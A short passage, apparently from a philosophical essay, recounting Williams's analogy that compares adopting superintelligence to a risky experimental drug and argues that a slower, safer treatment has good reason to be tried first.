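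Williams compares such a society to a man who is slowly becoming mentally ill and foresees that he will murder someone unless he gets help. The man ought to see a psychiatrist, even though going shopping instead would not be murder. Superintelligence would be more like an experimental drug that might cure him within a week or make him violent for the rest of his life. If a slower and safer treatment were available, he would have good reason to try it first, even though he might kill someone before it worked.
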